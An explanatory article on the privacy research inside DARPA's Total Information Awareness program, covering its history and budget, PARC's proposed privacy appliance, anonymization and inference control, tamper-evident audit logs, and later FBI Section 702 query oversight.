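# Privacy-protecting technologies in the Total Information Awareness program

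## What was the privacy program inside Total Information Awareness, and what became of it?

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a counterterrorism research program launched after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Its managers wanted software that would help intelligence analysts detect terrorist plots before they were carried out, partly by searching records of everyday transactions. Because most of these records concern people who are not suspected of anything, DARPA also funded Genisys Privacy Protection, a companion project meant to let analysts search the records while hiding the identities in them. Congress cut off TIA's funding in September 2003, after less than a year of public controversy. The privacy project ended with TIA, but much of the other research continued elsewhere.

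DARPA ran TIA through its Information Awareness Office (IAO), which it set up in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had left the Reagan administration in 1986 over the Iran-Contra scandal. Other IAO programs built components, such as translation software and tools for finding links between people, and TIA was to join the useful ones into a single network. In May 2003 DARPA changed "Total" to "Terrorism". DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) says the agency made the change because the old name had led some people to imagine a system for compiling dossiers on U.S. citizens.

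### Looking for plots in ordinary records

Terrorists cannot mount an attack without travelling, renting, buying and training, and those acts leave records. Poindexter called these records the "transaction space" in an August 2002 speech, which is quoted at length in the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). Under the plan DARPA described to Congress, a "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine an attack and work out what its planners would have to do beforehand. The team would then list the transactions involved, such as buying airline tickets for a reconnaissance trip, paying for specialized training or purchasing bomb materials. Other analysts would search for that pattern of transactions in whatever databases the law let them use.

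The September 11 attacks were the motivating case for Total Information Awareness. The hijackers had taken flying lessons with no interest in takeoff or landing, bought one-way tickets late and in cash, received deposits from abroad and telephoned one another. None of these acts was unlawful on its own, but the program's supporters thought a computer might have connected these acts in time to stop the attacks.

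Ordinary detective work uses subject-based queries, which start from a known suspect and look up details such as which flights he took and who shared his address. A pattern-based query starts without a name. It searches for anyone who, for example, took flying lessons, received money from abroad and paid cash for a one-way ticket, and a computer can find them only by going through the records of a great many innocent people. The National Research Council described pattern-based searching as TIA's main goal. The program would analyze transactions in bulk, find the pattern, and only then identify individuals for ordinary investigation.

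Genisys, another IAO program, would have made such searching much easier. It would have let an analyst query many separate databases without knowing where the information was or how each database arranged it. DARPA stressed that the records would stay with their owners and that it was not building a central database. Poindexter had been less clear about this in his speech, where he said he wanted the relevant information, once extracted, in "large-scale repositories". Either way, one analyst could have seen much more information about many more people. DARPA acknowledged that Americans were "rightfully concerned" about that, and Genisys Privacy Protection was its technical response.

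### The study behind the research agenda

The privacy program's agenda came from *Security with Privacy*, a study that DARPA commissioned in 2002 from its advisory group ISAT. According to an audit by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), the panel concluded that existing technologies could permit surveillance while limiting the exposure of individuals. The panel pointed to automatic records of who had consulted a database, methods of hiding identities during searches of millions of records, and ways of separating databases and blocking unauthorized people. It also described selective revelation, in which a barrier between the analyst and the data lets through only a sanitized answer. The National Research Council treated the device that DARPA's contractor later proposed as one attempt to build that barrier.

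The panel had found promising techniques, but they were not yet a system that anyone could install. The same panel recommended that the Defense Department do more research on privacy, and DARPA later planned several years of development for tools of these kinds.

The public learned of the study because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group in Washington, sued the Defense Department for documents about TIA. The department released only this study in response, according to a December 19 entry in EPIC's *Previous Top News 2002* (2002). The panel had written that the study was "not a review of Total Information Awareness" and had left policy questions aside, so nobody could fairly cite the study as outside approval of the program.

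The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General later charged that DARPA and its Pentagon superiors acted specifically on privacy only after Congress and the public began to object. The press controversy broke in November 2002, and EPIC had the finished technical study by the third week of December, so some of the thinking behind it almost certainly came before the outcry. The charge fits the later steps better, since the Pentagon's internal oversight board first met in February 2003 and the main research contract dates from that April.

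### Budget and schedule

DARPA set out its plans in the May 2003 report, which Congress had demanded that February as a condition of further funding. The figures below are in millions of dollars. U.S. fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2003 began in October 2002.

| Program | Fiscal 2003 | Fiscal 2004 | Fiscal 2005 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIA (integration only) | 9.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 53.8 |
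| Genisys | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 22.8 |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 13.8 |

Genisys Privacy Protection's budget was about a quarter the size of the integration program's, but integration was only one part of the effort. DARPA listed nine programs, including Genisys Privacy Protection, as relevant to discussions of tools that could raise serious privacy issues if agencies applied them to Americans' data. The nine budgets totaled roughly $198 million over the three years, and Genisys Privacy Protection accounted for 7 percent of that.

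The order of the work mattered at least as much. DARPA scheduled the first TIA prototype for the last three months of 2002, and by the following May nine military and intelligence organizations had agreed to join the experimental network, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA). The first privacy algorithms were due between July and September 2003. A "trusted guard", a component that would stand between analyst and data and enforce the rules, was to follow a year later. Algorithms for automating audits and detecting privacy violations were due only in the summer of 2006. DARPA did promise an unalterable record of analysts' activity sooner, in fiscal 2004, but for two years after that people would have had to search it without automated help. This schedule put the analysis tools about nine months ahead of the first privacy algorithms and nearly four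 years ahead of the automated audit.

DARPA argued that the early tests did not need the safeguards because they used only two kinds of data. The first was foreign intelligence that the government had already obtained lawfully. Analysts on the network used it, for instance, to look for connections in information from detainees from Afghanistan and to assess Iraqi weapons. The second was synthetic data about invented people and their purchases, which researchers used to test the search for suspicious patterns. As of May 2003, those pattern tests had barely begun, and DARPA had no results on whether the method could keep false alarms manageable.

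The defense is hard to fault for the synthetic data, because the people in it were not real, but it is weaker for the program as a whole. DARPA designed its prototypes to stay with the agencies that tested them, and the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General observed that TIA was being developed and moved into operational use at the same time. The auditors also found that three contracts for TIA's architecture included no privacy deliverables, although a fourth agreement had one, from a subcontractor. They wanted a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of what personal information a system will handle and how to limit the risk. DARPA's director replied that the law did not require one for this research and that the agency was not building a system for domestic law enforcement. The auditors agreed that the law did not require an assessment but said it would be prudent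 to do one anyway. In response to the claim about law enforcement, they quoted a senior Pentagon official who had told the press that TIA, if it proved useful, would go to law enforcement agencies as well as intelligence agencies. They did not find that anyone had violated privacy policy.

### The contract with PARC

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the Xerox laboratory in California, won the contract to build the safeguards. Nextgov's *DARPA funds TIA privacy study* reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded it on DARPA's behalf on April 10, 2003, for 42 months and more than $3.5 million. The contract would have run until October 2006, just past the last scheduled milestone. Patrick McCabe, the Air Force's program manager, expected software that would mask anyone whose activities aroused suspicion until an investigator got further authorization. The plans also included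 "aliasing" methods and software agents that would delete data automatically.

Teresa Lunt, a former DARPA program manager, led the work. Her team's central idea was a "privacy appliance", which she compared to a firewall between the analyst and the database (Nextgov, *Researchers still defending terror program*, 2003).

DARPA's public position made the project awkward to explain. In the same article, Brian Sharkey, whose company worked on TIA, insisted that the researchers were not mining data on U.S. citizens, while PARC was designing protections in case someone later did. PARC's Mark Bernstein wrote in eWeek in August 2003 that DARPA was investigating whether access to privately held data would measurably help deter terrorism, and that PARC was researching how to protect individuals "if such access were allowed". DARPA had similarly told Congress that such safeguards would be essential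 if anyone ever considered using databases that contained information about Americans. DARPA's statement is compatible with Sharkey's, but a reader could understandably take it to mean that such use was planned.

### The funding ban and where the research went

Poindexter left DARPA in August 2003. The following month, Congress ended the program through section 8131 of the Defense Department's appropriations act for fiscal 2004, which barred the government from committing any funds to TIA. The section defined TIA to include successor programs and "individual components", which was broad enough to cover Genisys Privacy Protection. The act became law on September 30, 2003, when PARC had held its contract for less than six months. That was the last day of the quarter in which PARC's first algorithms were due.

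The lawmakers who settled the final text also ordered DARPA to close the IAO immediately. Their explanation, in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), listed four projects that could continue at DARPA, and the privacy program was not among them. Two of the four were on wargaming, one was on speech and text in foreign languages, and the fourth, Bio-ALIRT, monitored health data for signs of a biological attack.

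But Section 8131's ban did not apply to "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. Congress described these tools in a classified annex and funded them through the intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy them only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against non-U.S. citizens. A Senate aide told reporters that the transferred programs included collaboration software, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed*.

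In February 2004 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by CBS News, that some of Poindexter's projects had gone to intelligence offices. It also reported that Congress had left alone a separate $64 million program at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which sponsored research for the intelligence agencies and had used some of the same researchers. In 2006 Shane Harris reported in the *National Journal* that the work, often under the same contracts but with new project names, had moved to a group that built technology mainly for the NSA. Harris discussed his reporting in an interview, Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside*, and the National Research Council repeated his account in 2008. Schneier (2006) identifies the group as ARDA.

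That identification comes from Schneier (2006), *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, which names two of the pieces that moved. The prototype architecture meant to tie all the TIA tools together became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a program of collaboration and decision aids, became "Topsail". These later accounts rely heavily on Harris's reporting, so they are not fully independent confirmations, but the Associated Press had reached the same broad conclusion two years earlier from its own official sources.

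The privacy work found no such sponsor. Lunt offered to adapt her software to ARDA's research, which closely resembled Poindexter's, but ARDA turned her down, according to the Associated Press story *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* (CBS News, 2004). She said ARDA wanted to avoid any area that Congress did not want to fund. ARDA declined to say whether it was sponsoring its own privacy research.

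The ban cannot be the whole explanation, because a second privacy project, which the ban did not cover, also stalled. Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had developed software to conceal patients' names in Bio-ALIRT, one of the four projects that Congress had expressly allowed to continue. She said officials told her they might want to continue the work, but "they came through with zero dollars". DARPA had paid for the software but never for a public field test.

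### What PARC left behind

PARC's final report, *Protecting the Privacy of Individuals in Terrorist Tracking Applications* (Golle, Thornton and colleagues, 2005; Defense Department document ADA433707), appeared more than a year before the contract's original end date. Its abstract describes a "proposed solution" with three elements: inference control, to block queries that would together identify an ordinary citizen; access control, to release identities only to authorized users; and audit logs that nobody could alter. The abstract doesn't mention a finished appliance, test results, or the data-expunging agents from the 2003 plan.

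Some software probably existed, since Lunt had something to offer ARDA and the Associated Press described her program as shielding identities, restricting each analyst's access and keeping a permanent record. Outsiders had no way to check how well it did any of this. The National Research Council reported that no prototype of the privacy appliance had become public by 2008, and the council did not expect one soon.

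## How could analysts search records without seeing whose they were?

PARC's privacy appliance would search the full records, including names, but show the analyst only as much of the result as they had permission to see. In *Privacy in Sensor Webs and Distributed Information Systems* (2002), J. D. Tygar, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined an analyst asking whether anyone had recently bought unusual quantities of certain chemicals and also rented a large truck.

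### How a query would travel

An analyst would submit each query with credentials and the legal or policy authority for asking. The appliance would check both and refuse any query that the rules forbade. It would then run the search, remove or blur identifying details, and test whether the answer could expose someone when combined with earlier answers. Finally, it would send back what remained and log the exchange. *Privacy Appliance Is OK* (Bernstein, 2003) says these protections would supplement the data owner's own controls, so a company that granted broad access would not thereby expose its customers. Analysts would need the equivalent of a search warrant to see personally identifiable data.

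The chemical supplier and the truck-rental firm keep separate records, and Genisys would have left those records where they were. Tygar pointed out that this left no central place for a barrier, so each database would need its own and the barriers would have to work together. PARC planned an appliance for each source and another, run by an independent organization, for queries that crossed sources. The extra appliance mattered because two harmless answers can identify someone when an analyst combines them. For example, the supplier's appliance might report that the buyer lives in a certain town of 900 people, and the rental firm's that the renter is a woman of 71. Many people fit either description, but a town that size has very few women of 71.

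To find out whether the buyer and the renter are the same person, a machine has to compare their identities. The National Research Council's *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program* (2008), an appendix to its study of counterterrorism and privacy, inferred that PARC would do this behind the barrier with multiparty computation. This cryptographic method lets several parties compute a joint answer without showing one another their data. It keeps the inputs secret but does not determine whether the answer is safe to release. The council asked how PARC would combine the method with controls on the answers, and found that researchers had done little to connect the two.

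The appliance also had to apply the right rules to each kind of data. U.S. law treats video rentals differently from airline tickets, and information about U.S. persons differently from information about foreigners. A computer can follow such rules only if someone has labeled the data correctly, and Tygar warned that much older data had wrong labels or none. He said labeling had been a "spectacular failure" in an earlier Defense Department security standard. He was more hopeful about using labels only to advise people or help them review decisions, but the appliance was supposed to enforce its rules automatically, which is harder.

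### Anonymization and the linking code

The simplest protection was to return less detail. Poindexter and Robert Popp, his former deputy at the IAO, later gave the example of a record with a person's full name, telephone number and address. The anonymized version would keep only the first name, area code and state, such as "Maria, 415, California", which could describe many people.

But an analyst who gets only such fragments can't tell whether the Maria who bought chemicals is the Maria who rented a truck. Popp and Poindexter accepted that each person's records would therefore need a common code that meant nothing in itself. The code makes the search possible but undoes much of the blurring. Suppose the records under code 7731 show a truck rental in Fresno on May 3, a flight to Denver on May 9 and a pharmacy purchase on May 12. Hundreds of people may match each record, but probably only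 one matches all three. Anyone who knows about those three events can work out who 7731 is and then read everything else filed under the code.

The National Research Council's *The Science and Technology of Privacy Protection* (2008), another appendix to the same study, describes this weakness in records of who contacts whom. Researchers replace the names with meaningless codes and keep the pattern of contacts. Someone who knows about a few of those contacts from another source can find the matching part of the pattern, put names back on the codes and learn about contacts that were meant to stay hidden.

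A more careful method, k-anonymity, requires each person's record to match a minimum number of others on its quasi-identifiers. These are details such as birth year and ZIP code that do not name a person but can single one out in combination. A set of records is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. In the invented example below, k is 3.

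| Birth year and ZIP code on file | Birth year and ZIP code released | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1961, 94301 | 1960s, 943xx | Fertilizer |
| 1964, 94304 | 1960s, 943xx | Fertilizer |
| 1968, 94306 | 1960s, 943xx | Fertilizer |
| 1972, 94110 | 1970s, 941xx | Paint |
| 1975, 94114 | 1970s, 941xx | Fertilizer |
| 1979, 94117 | 1970s, 941xx | Garden tools |

The released columns don't show which of the first three records belongs to the person born in 1964, but all three people bought fertilizer. A neighbor who knows that this person is in the data and was born in the 1960s therefore learns what he bought. The National Research Council gives a similar case in which someone sees an ambulance at the house next door, looks up the hospital's k-anonymous emergency records the next day and narrows the neighbor's medical complaint to a short list.

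The council also objected that PARC and Latanya Sweeney, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who had worked on Bio-ALIRT, both invoked k-anonymity but gave few details of how it would work in a search for terrorists. Neither explained what an analyst could do with grouped data. PARC's own researchers noted a further problem in *Systems and methods for protecting privacy* (Lunt, Greene and colleagues, 2010), a patent that PARC applied for in December 2004. They observed that such methods assume all the relevant information is in one place, while in practice it is scattered among many sources.

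### Selective revelation

Investigators eventually need a name, and selective revelation was the proposed way to get from anonymous data to one. In Tygar's example, the system would answer the question about chemicals and a truck with only "yes" or "no". If the answer was "no", the inquiry would end. If it was "yes", the analyst could take that answer to a judge or another appropriate body and ask for permission to learn the person's name or something else about him. Other queries might first return statistics or broad categories, and the analyst would have to use the results so far to justify each further release.

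In *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance Using Selective Revelation*, Sweeney (2005) proposed a version with more steps, most of them automatic, and called it a "sliding scale of identifiability". In normal operation, the surveillance software sees only data shown to be anonymous. If it detects unusual activity, it receives de-identified data on those cases. These data carry no names but might still allow someone to identify the people. The data become more identifiable as the evidence grows, and the software receives explicit identities only at the last step.

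She had built such a system to detect bioterrorism, which she described in *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance Using Databases from Daily Life*. Hospitals, physicians and laboratories sent medical data to a public health agency, and an algorithm from the Centers for Disease Control searched anonymized records for an unusual number of respiratory cases. If it found one, the system automatically released more detail. With further evidence of an outbreak, it released fully identified records, as public health law allowed.

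Detecting a disease outbreak was an easier problem than TIA's because an outbreak raises a total, which analysts can see without knowing who the patients are. A plot by five people would not noticeably change any total, so the software would have to pick out those five from everyone else at the first step, when the data are supposed to be anonymous.

### Why most matches would be innocent people

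The rarity of terrorists creates another difficulty, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the databases cover 200 million people, of whom 1,000 are terrorists. Suppose also that the search pattern matches 90 percent of the terrorists and only one innocent person in a thousand, which is far better than anyone has reason to expect.

The search then finds 900 terrorists and about 200,000 innocent people. Only one match in 223 is a terrorist, and more than 99.5 percent of the matches are innocent. In general, if p is the share of terrorists in the population, s the share of terrorists whom the pattern matches and f the share of innocent people whom it matches, the proportion of matches who are terrorists is

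ps / (ps + f(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, f must also be tiny. For even half of the people matched to be terrorists, the pattern could match at most about one in 222,000 innocent people.

A judge who heard only "yes" would learn almost nothing, because a pattern that fits 200,000 innocent people will produce a "yes" whether or not there are any terrorists in the data. The judge would at least need to know how many people matched and how often the pattern had been wrong before.

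Popp and Poindexter replied that nobody would act on the first list. Analysts would refine the query in stages while the data stayed anonymous, and people would review the results at each stage. No one could act until an outside legal authority had found probable cause. They compared this to hunting submarines, where operators rule out false sonar contacts step by step. An identification would lead to more investigation, not directly to an arrest.

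The arithmetic supports them if each stage brings new evidence. If a second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first's, it would leave 810 terrorists and about 200 innocent people, so four out of five remaining matches would be real. But the errors may well be related. A farmer who buys fertilizer and rents trucks is also likely to buy fuel in bulk, so a second test for fuel purchases would match him again. If one in ten of the innocent matches passed the second test, about 20,000 would remain beside the 810 terrorists, and 96 percent of the list would still be innocent. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the real patterns and data, and DARPA had published no results on either.

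Errors in the records can also make a person fit the pattern, as when someone else's truck rental ends up in his file. The National Research Council noted that a merged database is only as accurate as its worst source, and that mistakes in matching records to people add to the mistakes already there.

The reply also leaves out part of the harm. Popp and Poindexter held that a search violates someone's privacy only if that person suffers a tangible loss, such as an unwarranted arrest, and by that standard staged review prevents nearly all the damage. But the council counted the extra scrutiny of a wrongly matched person as itself a loss of privacy. Staged review requires that scrutiny, because analysts have to learn more about people to clear them.

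### Inference control

Selective revelation depends on limiting what an analyst can learn from the early answers, but even a series of yes-or-no answers can identify someone. If each question halves the number of people who could fit, 29 questions are enough to single out one person among 300 million. PARC's appliance therefore had to stop analysts from narrowing a search to a handful of people, according to InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering*.

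An obvious safeguard is to answer only questions about large groups. The textbook chapter *Inference Control* describes a "rule of three", under which a database gives no answer based on fewer than three people's data. An analyst can get around this rule by subtracting one answer from another. Suppose he asks a supplier's database how many customers bought a certain chemical, and the answer is 412. He then asks how many customers other than John Doe bought it, and the answer is 411. Both answers satisfy the rule, but together they show that Doe bought the chemical. As the National Research Council pointed out, encryption would not have helped, because nobody broke in and the database followed its rules.

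The appliance could instead keep track of each analyst's questions and refuse the one that completes the subtraction. The council objected that, for some kinds of query, working out whether a long series of answers reveals something about one person may take more computing than is feasible. It also objected that a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose the appliance answers the second question when Doe is not a buyer, because there is nothing to hide, and refuses when he is. The analyst can then infer from a refusal that Doe bought the chemical. To avoid this, the appliance would have to decide whether to refuse without using the true answer.

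Adding random error to each count makes it hard to tell a count of 412 from one of 411, but an analyst who repeats the question can average the errors away. The average of 100 answers is about ten times as accurate as a single answer. The system could prevent this by giving the same answer whenever a question is repeated, but a computer can't always tell when two differently worded questions mean the same thing.

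In 2003 Jessica Staddon, a member of PARC's team, published a paper on what she called dynamic inference control. A fixed rule protects people by locking some records in advance, even for users who would never combine them. A dynamic rule restricts access as queries come in. The simplest kind limits how much one user may learn. If five facts together would identify someone, the user may see any four, and the system refuses the fifth.

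A threshold for each user fails if two analysts share their results, so the software described in the patent by Lunt and colleagues considers earlier requests from a whole group as well as from one person. It also considers what is publicly known about the people in the data, then merges, generalizes or withholds parts of the answer. The patent is about data mining in general, and its opening example is a query about the average salary at a company, so it shows how PARC approached the problem but not that a counterterrorism version worked.

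### Outside information and merged files

No appliance can track everything an analyst already knows. Newspapers, public registers and an agency's own files can all supply the fact needed to identify someone. The National Research Council noted that medical records with only birthdates and ZIP codes can usually be matched to patients' names by merging them with a census database that lists all three. It also described how someone could use press reports about who was rescued after Hurricane Katrina to identify people in a confidential study of rare genetic diseases.

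Two members of the PARC team kept working on this problem after the contract ended. *Web-Based Inference Detection*, a paper by Staddon, Golle and Zimny presented in 2007, proposed semi-automated tools that extract telling keywords from a private document and search the web for them, to show the owner what a reader could infer if the document became public. These tools helped an owner decide about a release in advance, whereas TIA's appliance would have had to make such judgments by itself for every query.

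Merging anonymized records can identify people even without outside information. Suppose a hospital and a shop each publish k-anonymous records with k equal to 3, and John Doe is in a group of three in each. If he is the only person in both groups, anyone who compares the two releases can pick him out. The National Research Council said a clear lesson of the statistical research was that "safe releases" from separate databases do not guarantee privacy when merged. It credited PARC with recognizing the problem, since PARC's diagram had a separate appliance for the combined data. But PARC had not published a method for that appliance to make the combined data safe.

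The council's other objection was that an authorized user might request files that link each person's records exactly. Neither k-anonymity nor any other confidentiality technique limits what such files reveal, so privacy then depends on who is authorized and what they do with the files.

Better algorithms might have fixed some of these faults, but the council thought that one difficulty lay in the aim itself. Statistical privacy methods hide every individual, whereas a counterterrorism search has to expose a few. Even with a perfect profile of a terrorist, an idea the council called "magical thinking", it knew of no way for an analyst to search the data and learn only about the people who fit. It thought it might at most be possible to limit how much the analyst learned about everyone else.

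## How would misuse by analysts be recorded and caught?

Even when names are hidden, an analyst with permission to see them can look someone up for the wrong reason. Dempsey and Rosenzweig (2004), in *Technologies That Can Protect Privacy as Information Is Shared to Combat Terrorism*, describe a Los Angeles police officer who searched police computers for information about his ex-girlfriend and used it to stalk her. DARPA's answer to such abuse was an immutable audit, in which the privacy appliance would permanently log every access to data.

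Popp and Poindexter wrote that a log entry might contain the analyst's identity and credentials, the authority for the search, the date and time, and the data requested and returned. Dempsey and Rosenzweig also wanted the log to include the justification for each query. An improper search can look exactly like a proper one until a reviewer compares the stated justification with a case file.

Designers would still have to decide how much detail to keep in the log. The Markle Task Force's *Implementing a Trusted Information Sharing Environment* (2006), by a panel on security and information technology, gives the example of an employee who searches for one suspect and gets 25 possible matches. A log of only the query would omit the other people whose details he saw, but a log of everything returned might eventually contain more information than the database itself.

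### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who misuses a database has a reason to edit the log afterwards, and a system administrator can often do so. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and finding a different text with that fingerprint is practically impossible. Each new log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, as in this invented example, where the fingerprints are much shorter than real ones.

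| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:14, Analyst 12 searches truck rentals | none | a41 |
| 2 | 9:20, Analyst 12 looks up his ex-wife | a41 | 7c9 |
| 3 | 9:31, Analyst 30 searches flight records | 7c9 | e05 |

If Analyst 12 changes entry 2 to show a search for a known suspect, the entry's fingerprint changes to, say, 52b. Entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 7c9, so the mismatch reveals the change. Deleting entry 2 also creates a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose fingerprint is a41.

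If the analyst controls the whole log, however, he can also rewrite entry 3 to contain 52b. The forged chain is then consistent, but its last fingerprint is no longer e05. Only someone who kept a copy of e05 where the analyst could not alter it can detect the forgery.

An outside party must therefore hold at least the latest fingerprint. In *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (2004), Waters, Balfanz and colleagues proposed sending it to other servers at regular intervals, and mentioned that a newspaper could print it. A fingerprint can prove that someone changed the log, but it can't restore a lost entry. The Markle Task Force therefore suggested sending full copies to several sites, or splitting each record among them so that no single site could read it.

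In the abstract of PARC's final report, Golle and colleagues promised logs with "no possibility of alteration". Popp and Poindexter promised only that nobody could alter the logs undetected, which is closer to what the technique can deliver. Waters and colleagues acknowledged that nothing can stop an intruder who controls the logging computer from falsifying future entries or deleting entries not yet copied elsewhere. They described an earlier scheme by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey that makes such deletions detectable. The computer replaces its secret key after every entry, so an intruder never obtains the keys needed to forge earlier entries. A trusted party who kept the first key can check every entry.

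### Searching a log that almost nobody may read

The log itself would need protection. Tygar pointed out that foreign intelligence agents would be very interested in the queries a government runs. If the log also includes the answers, anyone who reads it can get around the database's access controls.

Encryption would keep the log secret but make it hard for overseers to use. To find one analyst's searches, they would have to decrypt every entry, including thousands unrelated to the inquiry. Waters and colleagues wanted an investigator to be able to open only the relevant entries. In their method, a trusted party called the audit escrow agent issues a separate key for each search term.

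Suppose Alice Smith searches a database for Ford cars. The logging server encrypts the log entry with a new random key, K. It picks out keywords such as "user: Alice Smith" and "keyword: ford", and for each one encrypts a copy of K together with a fixed marker. It stores these encrypted copies beside the entry and discards K. The label "user" distinguishes searches by Alice Smith from searches about her.

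An investigator who suspects an analyst named Alice Smith asks the escrow agent for the search key for "user: Alice Smith". If the agent agrees, the investigator tries that key on every entry. If the marker appears, the entry records one of her searches, and he also recovers K, the key that decrypts that entry. He can't read the other entries or use the search key to make one for any other term.

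The method works because the server can lock something under a keyword without being able to unlock it. The escrow agent keeps a secret number s and publishes two points on an elliptic curve, P and sP. The server converts the keyword into another point, Q, chooses a random number r, and hides K with a mask computed from

e(Q, sP)<sup>r</sup>.

Here e is a function called a pairing, for which e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)<sup>ab</sup>. The server stores rP beside the masked key. The investigator's key is sQ, and e(sQ, rP) equals the expression above, so he can remove the mask. The server never holds s, and a thief who breaks into it can't read the old entries.

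The researchers built a working version for database queries. On a 2.8-gigahertz Pentium 4, encrypting a keyword took 180 milliseconds the first time and 5 milliseconds after that. Searching took 81 milliseconds per entry, so searching a log of a million entries would have taken more than 22 hours. The researchers had designed a faster index but not yet built it. *Time-scoped searching of encrypted audit logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) added a way to restrict an investigator's search to particular periods.

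The 2004 paper by Waters and colleagues credits DARPA grant F30602-03-C-0037 but does not mention TIA or Genisys. Three of its four authors also wrote PARC's final report on the privacy project, so its funding very probably came from the same contract. If so, this log is a part of the project that outsiders could examine in detail and rebuild.

### Finding improper queries

A keyword search helps an investigator who already suspects someone, but to find unsuspected misuse, a person or a program has to look through everyone's queries. DARPA wanted PARC to write algorithms, due in 2006, that would spot unusual use of data and infer the purpose of "obscure and distributed query sets". An analyst might, for example, spread an improper inquiry over many harmless-looking searches.

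Software that looks for patterns of odd behavior can't use the encrypted log, because it can't read the entries. The Markle Task Force suggested a separate record for this purpose, which would hold less information and keep it for less time. That would reduce the exposure, though spies would probably want this record too.

Tygar recognized that finding improper queries in a huge log is a data-mining problem, much like the search for terrorists. It therefore produces false alarms in the same way. Suppose analysts run a million queries, 100 of them improper, and the software flags 90 of the improper queries and 1 percent of the proper ones. Auditors then have to check about 10,000 flagged queries, fewer than one in a hundred of which are improper.

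Auditors have an advantage over people hunting terrorists because each flagged query leads to a known employee, whose supervisor can ask for an explanation without investigating a member of the public. But software that flags unusual behavior will tend to miss a bad practice that has become normal in an office.

DARPA also wanted to track information after it left the database. It proposed "self-reporting data", which would send a tracking system its location and the identity of whoever opened it. Popp and Poindexter wanted the data to report what people were using it for as well, so that a central authority could correct information that later proved false. But a file can report only if the software that opens it supports this, and if an analyst photographs the screen or retypes a name, the copy reports nothing. DARPA's schedule included no milestone for the idea.

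### Who would control the appliance and its log

DARPA told Congress that "some appropriate oversight authority" would control the appliance but did not name one. Privacy advocates objected to this omission, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* column (2003), which also said that safeguards run by TIA's own planners offered little comfort.

Lunt, who led PARC's work, wanted the data owners to be in charge. "You can take it out of the government's hands," she told InformationWeek. Bernstein, PARC's president, likewise said owners would run the appliances on their own databases, and an independent organization would run only the cross-source appliance. Popp and Poindexter's 2006 diagram also places an independent operator between the government and data sources owned by companies or agencies. Their plan would send the log to a third-party oversight authority.

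Lunt's arrangement would have made it harder for an intelligence agency to loosen the rules quietly. It would have offered much less protection when the data owner was a government agency, as with the databases Genisys was meant to connect. It would also have raised a security problem for searches of company records. Dempsey and Rosenzweig noted that agencies were already reluctant to query commercial databases, because a vendor's employees could work out who was under investigation and perhaps warn them. Encrypting the log would keep those employees from reading it, but somebody else would have to hold the keys.

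Popp and Poindexter conceded that their plan assumed a trustworthy third party, and that this was "often the hardest problem to solve". The Markle Task Force suggested giving access to an agency's inspector general or to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Dempsey and Rosenzweig proposed that everyone, including the auditors, should be subject to audit, and that auditors' work should be cross-checked to measure its accuracy. Cryptography can help such an overseer detect a doctored log, but the overseer still has to read the log promptly and act on it.

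### The FBI's searches under Section 702

A later surveillance program shows how much depends on that last step. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from U.S. companies without individual warrants. This also brings in messages from Americans who communicate with those foreigners. FBI employees can then search the collected communications for a particular American, in what the government calls a U.S. person query. The FBI records these queries, and overseers outside the bureau review them. The case tests whether recording and review catch misuse, but not whether PARC's cryptography would have worked.

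Reviews caught misuse by FBI employees, who had searched for information about people involved in the 2020 George Floyd protests, defendants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and a member of the House Intelligence Committee, according to The Record. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the program, described the protest and January 6 searches in an April 2022 opinion. The government released it in May 2023, almost three years after the protests.

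The records were good enough to show what employees had done without anyone having to uncover a forged log, but the public learned of these searches years later. There were also too many searches to review thoroughly. The official counts for the first three years below come from The Record, the 2024 count from Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025), and the last from an FBI letter described in Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

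| Year | FBI U.S. person queries |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 (to November) | 7,413 |

The 2021 total averages more than 8,000 queries a day, so human reviewers could have examined only a small sample. The 2025 total averages about 20 a day, few enough for someone to check each one.

Part of the change came from a new default setting in the FBI's software, which since 2021 has required employees to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. In 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which barred the FBI from searching the data solely for evidence of a crime. ExecutiveGov, a news site covering federal agencies, credits that ban with reducing the number of queries. The ban may explain some of the drop in 2024, but the count had already fallen by 98 percent between 2021 and 2023.

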